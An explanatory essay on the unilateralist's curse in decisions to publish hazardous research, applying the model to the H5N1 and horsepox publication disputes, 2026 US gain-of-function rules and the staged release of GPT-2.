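# The unilateralist's curse in decisions to publish dangerous research and release AI models

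## What is the unilateralist's curse, and when does a decision to publish fall under it?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it on their own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The idea is relevant to decisions such as whether to publish the method for making a dangerous virus or put an AI model online where anyone can copy it.

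The paper opens with an imagined case in which a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people who want to build defences, but it could also help people who want a weapon. Most of the team think the risk is too great, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. Nobody in the story acts out of greed or malice. The outcome depends on the judgement of whoever rates publication most highly, and a larger team would be more likely to include someone who favours it enough to disclose the discovery.

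The team holds an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom separates a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the rest. He also describes an attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing them out. So a conference remark that includes no genetic sequence can still be dangerous, because the audience learns from it that airborne HIV is possible.

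### The model

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to make the argument. N agents each consider the same action, whose true value V* is positive if the action does good on balance and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V*. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, drawn independently from a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each agent acts if her estimate is above zero.

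Suppose V* is negative. An agent holds back only if her error is too small to push the estimate above zero, which has probability F(−V*). All N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error of judgement. F(1) is about 0.84, and the other figures follow from it. The right-hand column gives the chance of the opposite mistake, where nobody takes an action that is as beneficial as the first is harmful (V* = +1).

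| Agents able to act | Harmful action happens (V* = −1) | Good action does not happen (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 96.8% | practically 0 |

The columns differ because one mistaken agent is enough to cause a harmful release, while a good release fails to happen only if every agent is mistaken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a good release, pointing out that if one state finds a way to handle the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it.

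The worse an action is, the less likely it is to go ahead. With five agents, an action at V* = −0.1 goes ahead about 95% of the time, and one at V* = −2 about 11% of the time. Seriously harmful actions can still be likely to go ahead, because the probability depends on how large the harm is relative to the agents' errors in judging it. If the typical error doubles, the action at −2 goes ahead 58% of the time.

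The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from the winner's curse in auction theory. When bidders compete for something worth about the same to all of them, each estimates its value with some error, and the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has overpaid, and the overpayment tends to grow with the number of bidders. Unilateral publication has the same structure, except that the unilateralist is trying to do what is best for everyone rather than get a bargain for herself, and her mistake harms everyone rather than only her.

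The unilateralist's curse is compatible with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each member is more likely right than wrong and their errors are independent. The same five people illustrate both results. Their average estimate has a typical error of about 0.45, less than half of any one member's, but their highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the truth. At V* = −1, a majority of the five would wrongly favour the action about 3% of the time. The group therefore has enough information between them to decide correctly, but that information goes unused when any one member can act alone.

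### When publishing fits the model

A decision to publish falls under the unilateralist's curse when several people can each release the information, they share the same goal, their errors of judgment are at least partly independent, and nobody can take the release back. Real cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

With only one holder there is no curse, just the ordinary 16% risk that one person misjudges. But holders are hard to count, because they need not know each other and new ones can appear. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process, which made a bomb conceivable. He guessed, correctly, that others were running similar experiments. He told nobody until war broke out and he came to fear a German bomb. He then confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off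 Britain's bomb project. In 1979 staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, a secret that probably only four governments held. They printed it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either decision was wrong.

A shared aim is the condition that people most easily assume without checking. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) treats self-interest as a separate problem, in which a selfish agent can do damage because his interests diverge from the common good or because he overestimates his own gain. A scientist racing for priority, or a company racing a rival to market, is not acting for the public benefit, so learning that others rate that benefit lower will not hold them back. A commenter on the post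 *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that where people differ fundamentally over values, it also no longer follows that unilateral action happens more often than it should. Such people may agree on every fact and still have no common V* to misjudge.

Errors are seldom fully independent either. If five scientists rely on the same flawed risk assessment and have no other source of error, they are all right or all wrong together. The chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes is then the same as for a single scientist, 16% at V* = −1, compared with 58% when their errors are independent. If half the variance of each person's error is common to all five, the figure is roughly 41%. Shared errors weaken the curse but don't improve anyone's judgment, since a harmful release that all five favour would also survive a vote. Shared opinion can also make a dissenter seem more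 outnumbered than he is. Another commenter on the same post imagines a population in which 90% take their view from one guru. Their agreement looks like a consensus but carries about as much information as one person's opinion.

Publishing meets the last condition better than most actions do. Where people can undo an action, the curse is milder, though they still waste effort on reversing mistakes and may end up repeatedly undoing each other's work. Nobody can recall a genetic sequence after thousands of people have downloaded it, or a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run and alter an AI model. A decision to stay silent can be reversed, as when Rotblat kept quiet and later changed his mind. Each time a holder reconsiders, there is another chance that the most optimistic judgement will decide the outcome.

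The model treats release as a yes-or-no choice, but holders can also release part of a finding. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise disclosing hazardous findings in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. A paper without its methods has a different V* from the complete version, so holders who disagree about publishing the full text may well agree to publish a summary.

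### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist situation" for a case in which each member of a group can carry out or block an action, whatever the others think. The definition includes blocking to cover the spoiler case, the mirror image of the curse, in which any one agent can stop a good action. They propose a "principle of conformity" for people acting in such a situation for the common good. Under this principle, each person becomes less willing to act or block alone, by just enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to do this.

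The most obvious remedy is deliberation, in which agents pool their data and reasoning and act on the group's best joint estimate. In practice they may not know whom to talk to, and people who have heard all the same facts often still disagree. Dangerous information poses a worse problem, because discussing it may itself release it. Anyone who asks fifty virologists whether to publish airborne HIV has told them that it exists. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

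An agent can also correct her estimate without talking to anyone. Her decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so she should estimate the release's value assuming that everyone else has considered it and declined. Careful bidders at an auction do the same when they bid what the item would be worth given that they have won, a practice known as bid shading.

In the model, agents make this correction by requiring a higher estimate before they act. If V* comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and each estimate has normal noise of the same variance, the group does best when each agent acts only if her estimate exceeds a threshold T. The best T maximises the average of V* × [1 − F(T − V*)^N] over the possible values of V*. It is zero for a single agent, 0.54 for two, and 1 for four, which is one standard deviation above break-even. Four agents who use that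 threshold take the harmful action at V* = −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% with a threshold of zero. However, at V* = +1 they miss the good action about 6% of the time, while agents with a threshold of zero would almost never miss it.

To calculate those exact figures, every agent must know how many others there are, how V* and the errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that everyone else is applying the same threshold. A scientist with an alarming result usually knows none of this, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the method will typically be infeasible for human beings, who rarely have a numerical value for a decision anyway. The direction of the correction is more robust than its size. The more people who could publish, the stronger the case for publishing should look before any one of them does.

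The remaining route is deference, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Agents keep their own beliefs about the release but follow a rule about who acts. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member of the group decide, brings the risk at V* = −1 back down to the 16% of a single judge, though it doesn't protect the group against that judge's mistakes. More plausible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, where the holders cannot communicate, to publish only if one expects that most of them would approve. An imagined vote has the advantage of disclosing nothing.

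### Do people already correct for it?

An agent who sees the problem can raise her own bar for acting, so the curse may afflict only those who don't think about it. Sami Petersen argues this in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*. He accepts the 2016 result but objects to retellings that apply it to altruists in general. The result covers only altruists who act directly on their private impressions, and he shows that rational altruists would not do so.

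In his version, several scientists can each write a paper or stay silent. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist has a private impression that is correct with some probability, say 75%. Suppose they all write whenever their impression is favourable. A scientist's choice then matters only if all her colleagues stay silent, which means their impressions were unfavourable. With three scientists, one favourable impression against two unfavourable ones leaves a 25% chance that the paper is good, so she should stay silent. But her colleagues can reason the same way. If everyone stays silent regardless of their impressions, she can learn nothing from their silence, and her own impression is worth acting on again.

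Scientists can escape this circle by randomising. With 15 scientists who would each publish if the odds that the paper is good were better than even, Petersen finds an equilibrium in which a scientist with a favourable impression writes the paper about 15% of the time. By his formulas, a harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of being published, compared with nearly 99% if all 15 followed their impressions. A good paper has about an 18% chance of never appearing. Adding more scientists barely changes either figure. So rationality keeps harmful publication from becoming almost certain as the group grows, but the group still makes many mistakes. A majority vote among the same 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and Petersen advises scientists to collaborate.

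None of this refutes the original argument. An endnote in the 2013 draft already describes agents who see a green light that is right 75% of the time. They do best by acting on it only sometimes, and less often as their number grows. How people actually behave remains in dispute. Petersen cites a study of juries in which individuals responded to this kind of strategic consideration, and a study of US federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality.

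People did less well in a 1994 bidding experiment by Holt and Sherman, which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) tabulates. When the bid that fully corrected for the winner's curse was about 3, they bid 3.78 on average. In a variant where failing to correct makes bids too low, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1. Where failing to correct makes no difference, they bid 2.03, very close to the correct 2. They could evidently bid sensibly, but went wrong when they had to infer something from winning.

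*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test, a set of eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges; others were economic games with laypeople. Participants often imposed an event when, on their own information, it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. They also disliked bearing sole responsibility for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. But when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high, the fear of responsibility reduced the excess. This exception roughly fits a small team with a frightening result, but not a large field in which dozens of laboratories could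 publish. Answers to a scenario are also a weak guide to what someone will do with a paper that could make their career.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, calls the argument true but asks where it matters, since social institutions often catch individual errors without anyone having to reason well. He thinks a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug and also flags possible side effects should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because the long process from molecule to medicine has many stages devoted to finding side effects. He thinks this even though many competitors are screening molecules too, which might seem to make the curse a reason for restraint. He also doubts that a single city would start altering the world's climate over everyone else's objections. There would probably be international negotiations first, in which the parties would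 share their information and estimates.

He expects the curse to matter most for tail risks (small chances of enormous harm), in under-regulated areas, and with new technologies. Institutions learn little from rare disasters. Such disasters also leave so little data that each person's estimate depends on the model they favour, and the curse gets worse as estimates spread further apart. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, which arrived in the 1920s, when governments had little capacity to control pollution. He thought future AI combined all three problems, though he expressly excluded the AI of 2016.

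Under Armstrong's distinction, most publications of dangerous research are exposed to the curse. The malaria researcher passes her molecule to a series of people whose job is to stop it if something is wrong. A scientist who posts a hazardous sequence gives it to everybody at once, so colleagues, funders and journal editors have to do any checking beforehand.

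## Was the curse at work in the H5N1 bird flu papers and later disputes in biology?

Two papers on H5N1 bird flu, each by a different team, led to a dispute in 2011 and 2012. No security body looked at the work until both teams had finished their experiments and one lead scientist had described his results at a conference.

H5N1 rarely infects people and doesn't pass easily between them, but it often kills those it infects. By April 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) knew of 602 human cases, about 60% of them fatal, according to Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing*. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether the virus could adapt to spread among humans. At the time, nobody knew whether it could spread between mammals. Working independently, with US government funding, each team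 produced modified viruses that travelled through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Both used well-known techniques, according to *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the National Academies' summary of a workshop on the dispute.

### From the conference to the security review

Fouchier presented his results at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. Fouchier and colleagues (2012) write in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* that they left out some of the detail and consulted staff at the US National Institutes of Health, their collaborators and the conference organisers about making the results public. So Fouchier didn't act entirely alone, but he consulted funders and colleagues rather than security specialists. An earlier expert panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety in this kind of work. Scientific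 American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that one of its members, the virologist Robert Webster, recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

At that point each team could release its own findings, and nobody was trying to stop either one. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, gives this account in *H5N1* (2014).

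On 20 December 2011 the board advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members were unanimous, and the board had never given such advice before. In 2005 it had unanimously supported full publication of research that recreated the 1918 flu virus.

Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal authority to control publication or demand changes, and HHS described its recommendations as "non-binding" when it passed them on. The researchers and journals could still have published everything. But NIH houses the board and funds a lot of life science research, so Tu doubts that they had much leverage to refuse.

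The US government could formally block research findings by classifying them. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible, and the government is supposed to classify work when security requires control. The board instead proposed an option between publication and classification, in which only people with a legitimate need would get the details, but nobody had yet built a system for doing that.

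The researchers accepted the advice for the time being, and the journals held the papers back. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They eventually extended it to about a year. The pause was voluntary, so it bound only the scientists who signed it, although US agencies promised to observe it too.

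### The reversal

The WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16–17 February 2012, where they read the full and shortened papers under tight security. Like the board, they had no power to order or forbid publication. They disagreed with the board and favoured releasing the papers in full, once someone had reviewed the safety issues and prepared an explanation for the public.

They argued mainly that the results would help public health. Surveillance teams that knew which genetic changes to look for might notice a dangerous strain in birds earlier, and the data might also help with vaccines. They also thought that removing the details would achieve little. The methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, and there was no practical way to share the full version securely with laboratories around the world. This was a strong objection to the board's plan.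 But the group included people directly involved in the research, and its remit excluded the wider social questions, so it was better placed to judge the papers' value to flu science than the risk of an attack.

The NSABB met again on 29–30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data about the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

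The board's findings, which the National Academies reprint, show that the two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's revised paper contained. The majority thought the mutations it described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the modified viruses did spread this way and appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, so the paper would be immediately useful to someone planning an attack. The minority was less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

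They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected publication to improve surveillance and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, and that looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

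The majority changed its mind partly for practical reasons. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. That left members who had wanted a shortened paper to choose between publishing the details and withholding them from everyone. According to Tu, another member alleged that NIH had chosen speakers and briefings that favoured publication. Ehrlich, who voted with the minority, argues that an agency has a conflict of interest when it takes part in discussions about publishing research it funded.

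HHS accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, but Fouchier also had to deal with his own government.

### The Dutch licence and the question of who decides

Dutch export law covers knowledge as well as goods. It normally exempts fundamental research, but the authorities decided that Fouchier needed a licence to send his paper abroad for publication. Sending it without one risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. The National Academies report that the epidemiologist David Heymann told their workshop the government required the licence because the published version was supposed to omit part of the results. If he was right, the American advice to withhold details helped create a legal obstacle in the Netherlands.

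Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He later applied, and the government granted the licence on 27 April, CIDRAP reported. *Science* published his paper in June. The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains. The court did not settle whether a government may require export licences for papers like his.

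Critics also objected that an American committee was making a decision for the whole world. Ehrlich writes that countries that had supplied virus samples to the researchers feared they would not get to see the results. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair replied that the board had not meant to keep information from people with a legitimate need for it, or to let the United States dominate a global issue. But the objection applies to publication too, because a pandemic from a misused or escaped virus would reach countries that had no say in releasing the papers.

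### How well the dispute fits the curse

In autumn 2011 the dispute looked like a unilateralist situation. Either team could release its own findings, and an author rejected by one journal could try another. Both sides said they wanted to protect public health, and they disagreed mainly about the likelihood of harms and benefits. Nobody could have withdrawn the details once they were released.

The final decision fits the curse much less well, because the researchers waited. By the time the second paper appeared, the WHO group, two-thirds of the NSABB, the US government and the Dutch government had all supported or permitted publication. If publishing was a mistake, most of the people consulted made it. If any one board member had been able to block a paper, the six dissenters could have stopped Fouchier's. In December the board would have reached the same result under almost any rule, because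 no member wanted full publication.

The Malta talk is a better candidate for the curse. A small group decided to reveal that airborne transmission between mammals was possible, which was useful information even without the methods. Other scientists had also learned about the work through ordinary collaboration, so by December the board could control only part of the information. Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile", according to Tu, but that goes too far, since a full description still helps people without contacts in the field.

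Ebright wanted scientists to stop such experiments, and many other critics also thought the real mistake was making the viruses. A virus can escape from a laboratory whether or not anyone publishes a paper about it. In 2014 US government laboratories reported several safety failures, including one in which deadly H5N1 contaminated samples of a much milder bird flu. Epstein describes how scientists then split into two camps. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks and safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was essential, that researchers could do it safely, and that its unpredictable results made its risks and benefits hard to assess accurately.

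The curse can also affect the decision to do an experiment, because each capable laboratory may decide for itself. A rule about publication comes too late to prevent that. The H5N1 dispute is also weak evidence about how often the curse causes harm. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments over publication largely unresolved, and the papers can't be counted as a harmful release unless we know that releasing them did more harm than good.

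### Horsepox

In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis applied the curse by name to a later case. The virologist David Evans had told a WHO meeting in November 2016 that his team had made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in humans, but it is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected before it was eradicated. Lewis asked whether this was a case of one scientist in 100 pursuing research that ought to be left alone. Even if each of the 100 independently had only a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%.

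The paper's route to publication also resembles the model. Two leading journals rejected it before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). An author who can keep submitting needs only one editor to accept. But journals reject papers for many reasons, and the first two rejections may not have been about safety. It is also doubtful that everyone involved shared the same aim, as the model assumes, since a drug company, Tonix, had an interest in the work and announced it in a press release.

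How much harm the paper could do depends on what people already knew. Critics thought it removed uncertainties for anyone who wanted to make smallpox. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* argues that the experiment only demonstrated "already assumed scientific capabilities", which would exist whatever the policy. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans write that their result shows synthetic biology could probably produce any viral pathogen. Specialists may well have assumed this already, but a published demonstration can still persuade people who had doubted it.

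Publicity can add to the harm. Esvelt, in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), points out that the published methods led to media coverage that explained the implications to a much wider audience. Public criticism of the paper, including Lewis's article, arguably did some of this too. Esvelt proposes better screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which would make the information harder to use. At the time, most DNA synthesis firms were outside the screening system.

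### Is it safer to talk about catastrophic risks or keep quiet?

Lewis and colleagues give examples of harm from both openness and secrecy. Al-Qaeda began a biological weapons programme after noticing how worried Americans were about bioterrorism, so even a warning can give someone the idea. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Withholding the sequence limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

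Experts had been similarly divided in 2001, when Australian scientists published their accidental discovery of a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Some feared that others would use the idea to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The Australian government decided that publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. The paper also prompted work on smallpox drugs, since it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

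Lewis and colleagues conclude that how much to disclose depends partly on who might misuse the information. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, they will probably discover an easy idea themselves, so sharing it does little harm and helps defenders. But publishing even an easy idea may help numerous, unskilled adversaries past an obstacle that would have stopped most of them. When the danger is uncertain, they recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

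Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people working out how to do the most good, have debated how to apply this to their own discussions of catastrophic risk. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that for some ideas, telling one key researcher or publishing in an obscure specialist journal brings almost all the benefit with little of the risk, because it attracts much less attention than a public post would.

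The argument against secrecy is that it leaves well-meaning people ignorant of what they should avoid spreading. If worried people can't explain their reasons or agree on common rules, discussion may move to places with no rules. The examples from biology don't settle whether open discussion does more harm than good, but they suggest that warnings about a general type of danger are easier to justify than detailed accounts of how to cause it.

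### US rules in late 2026

US policy now concentrates on stopping dangerous experiments before they begin. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaces the 2024 rules and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means research that could seriously harm society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, which include making it more transmissible, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would probably fall under the ban, and so might the 1918 flu reconstruction, whose publication the NSABB supported.

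A new independent body will review proposals that might meet the definition and send a recommendation to the funding agency. Researchers who break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years.

The policy counts an information hazard as a possible serious harm, and a grant may require researchers to take precautions with sensitive results. The policy is much less strict about journals, saying only that they "should consider" creating review procedures and that editors "could consider" stricter review for papers with such results. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the preparedness office within HHS, adds that the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

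Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Research that NIH has already flagged as potentially dangerous stays on hold until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Scientists are divided over the policy, and even some who favour tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

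The ban also applies only to federal money. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, but it acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. A privately funded laboratory with no federal grants to lose can still decide for itself whether to do the experiment and publish the results, unless another law prevents it.

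## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show, and what norms followed?

When OpenAI finished GPT-2 in early 2019, no funder or review board had a say in whether the company published it. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word in a text, and by doing this repeatedly it could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI announced it in February but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts on social media, according to its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

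OpenAI wasn't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. It also wanted AI researchers to start working out publication norms, meaning a field's shared expectations about what research to release, when, in how much detail and to whom. In May it adopted staged release, publishing stronger versions one at a time and studying misuse in between. The versions differed in their number of parameters (also called weights), and the larger ones generally wrote more reliably.

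| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Readers' credibility rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University collected the ratings in a survey. OpenAI cited them as a reason to finish the release, because readers found the largest version only slightly more convincing than the one already public.

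### The other groups that could release it

In February OpenAI was the only group known to have a model like GPT-2, though it didn't know how soon other laboratories would build one. A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches AI, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that ten rented servers could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. This was a unilateralist situation because any group with a full-sized copy could publish it whatever OpenAI decided.

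Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, came close to doing so. He trained a copy on computing power that Google gave researchers for free, and announced that he would release it on 1 July. He also published a long defence of his plan and asked readers to show him where he was wrong. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not convince him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Leahy came to think that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 did, because someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns.

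Leahy still stood by most of his original arguments, so he roughly followed Bostrom and colleagues' advice to comply in action and defy in thought. But his copy was weaker than even the smallest official version, so publishing it would have given attackers nothing new, and he lost little by withholding it. He agreed that the decision was symbolic. His decision shows that a determined critic could be persuaded to follow a norm, but we don't know whether he would have withheld a model that worked.

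Two master's students at Brown University did have a working model and published it in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models and that the computing was worth about $50,000, in line with Howard's estimate. They reasoned that secrecy offered little protection because many other people could build such a model, and that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

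The Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 partly by adapting the code for Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had designed to write fake news so that people could study defences against it. The Grover team published its code but at first shared the larger weights only with researchers who emailed to ask, according to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Although the team was careful with its own weights, its published code made it easier to replace the ones OpenAI was withholding.

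Hugging Face, which develops language software, also decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and Lawfare reports that the company limited the release of a chatbot and explained how people could misuse it. AI21 Labs released only a version of its model about as large as those already public. Salesforce, however, published its model, CTRL, in full. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but thought the danger was a reason to give researchers access.

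Most of the known holders of a full-sized model waited, but one group's release was enough to make such a model public. Poor communication made coordination harder. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions but failed, and Solaiman and colleagues say that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how other replications were going. OpenAI found these conversations difficult because they involved unreleased, proprietary systems and it often wasn't clear whom to contact.

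### Would an early release have done harm?

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation and organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the people involved seemed to have little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to media attention after the February announcement. The warning had evidently created a small attention hazard. By November OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

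Monitoring public forums reveals little about skilled criminals or states, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with its models. Its outside partners also showed that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better samples.

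Detection was only a partial defence. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a site with a million human-written posts a day, a 5% error rate would falsely flag 50,000 of them, and a 0.1% error rate would still flag 1,000.

The detection work also weakened one of the Brown team's arguments. Grover's makers had found that the best detector of a model's writing was the model itself, which is a reason to release it. But OpenAI got better results from a model that doesn't generate text, trained on examples of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI had published a set of such examples in May, six months before it released the largest model, so defenders could do much of this work without the weights.

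By the final release, OpenAI conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. It had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so motivated people could reproduce the larger ones.

Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The closest comparison is the Brown copy, a model of the same size that was public for more than two months before OpenAI reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. An early release would probably have done little visible harm in the short term. However, platforms and readers had had six months' warning by the time the Brown model appeared, and the people most able to misuse it were also the hardest to observe.

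If releasing GPT-2 was harmless or beneficial, the Brown students were right and the curse did no damage here. In that case, the main downside was that researchers without $50,000 waited nine months for the full model. So the episode is better evidence of how holders behave than of how dangerous the model was.

### Was withholding the unilateral act?

Many machine-learning researchers saw the February announcement as an attempt to generate hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called OpenAI's withholding of the model a "unilateral decision" that endangered the field's habit of open publication. It feared that private laboratories would take the decision as permission to publish less.

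OpenAI decided alone to withhold GPT-2, but a lone decision to withhold constrains others less than a lone decision to release, because other holders can still release. In the model from the first section, six independent holders release something harmful (V* = −1) about 65% of the time. If one of them is certain to withhold, the other five still release it about 58% of the time. One holder's refusal prevents release only while nobody else has a copy, and the Brown students, Gokaslan and Cohen, showed that OpenAI wouldn't stay the only holder. OpenAI could also reverse its decision, as it did in November, while Gokaslan and Cohen couldn't have undone their release.

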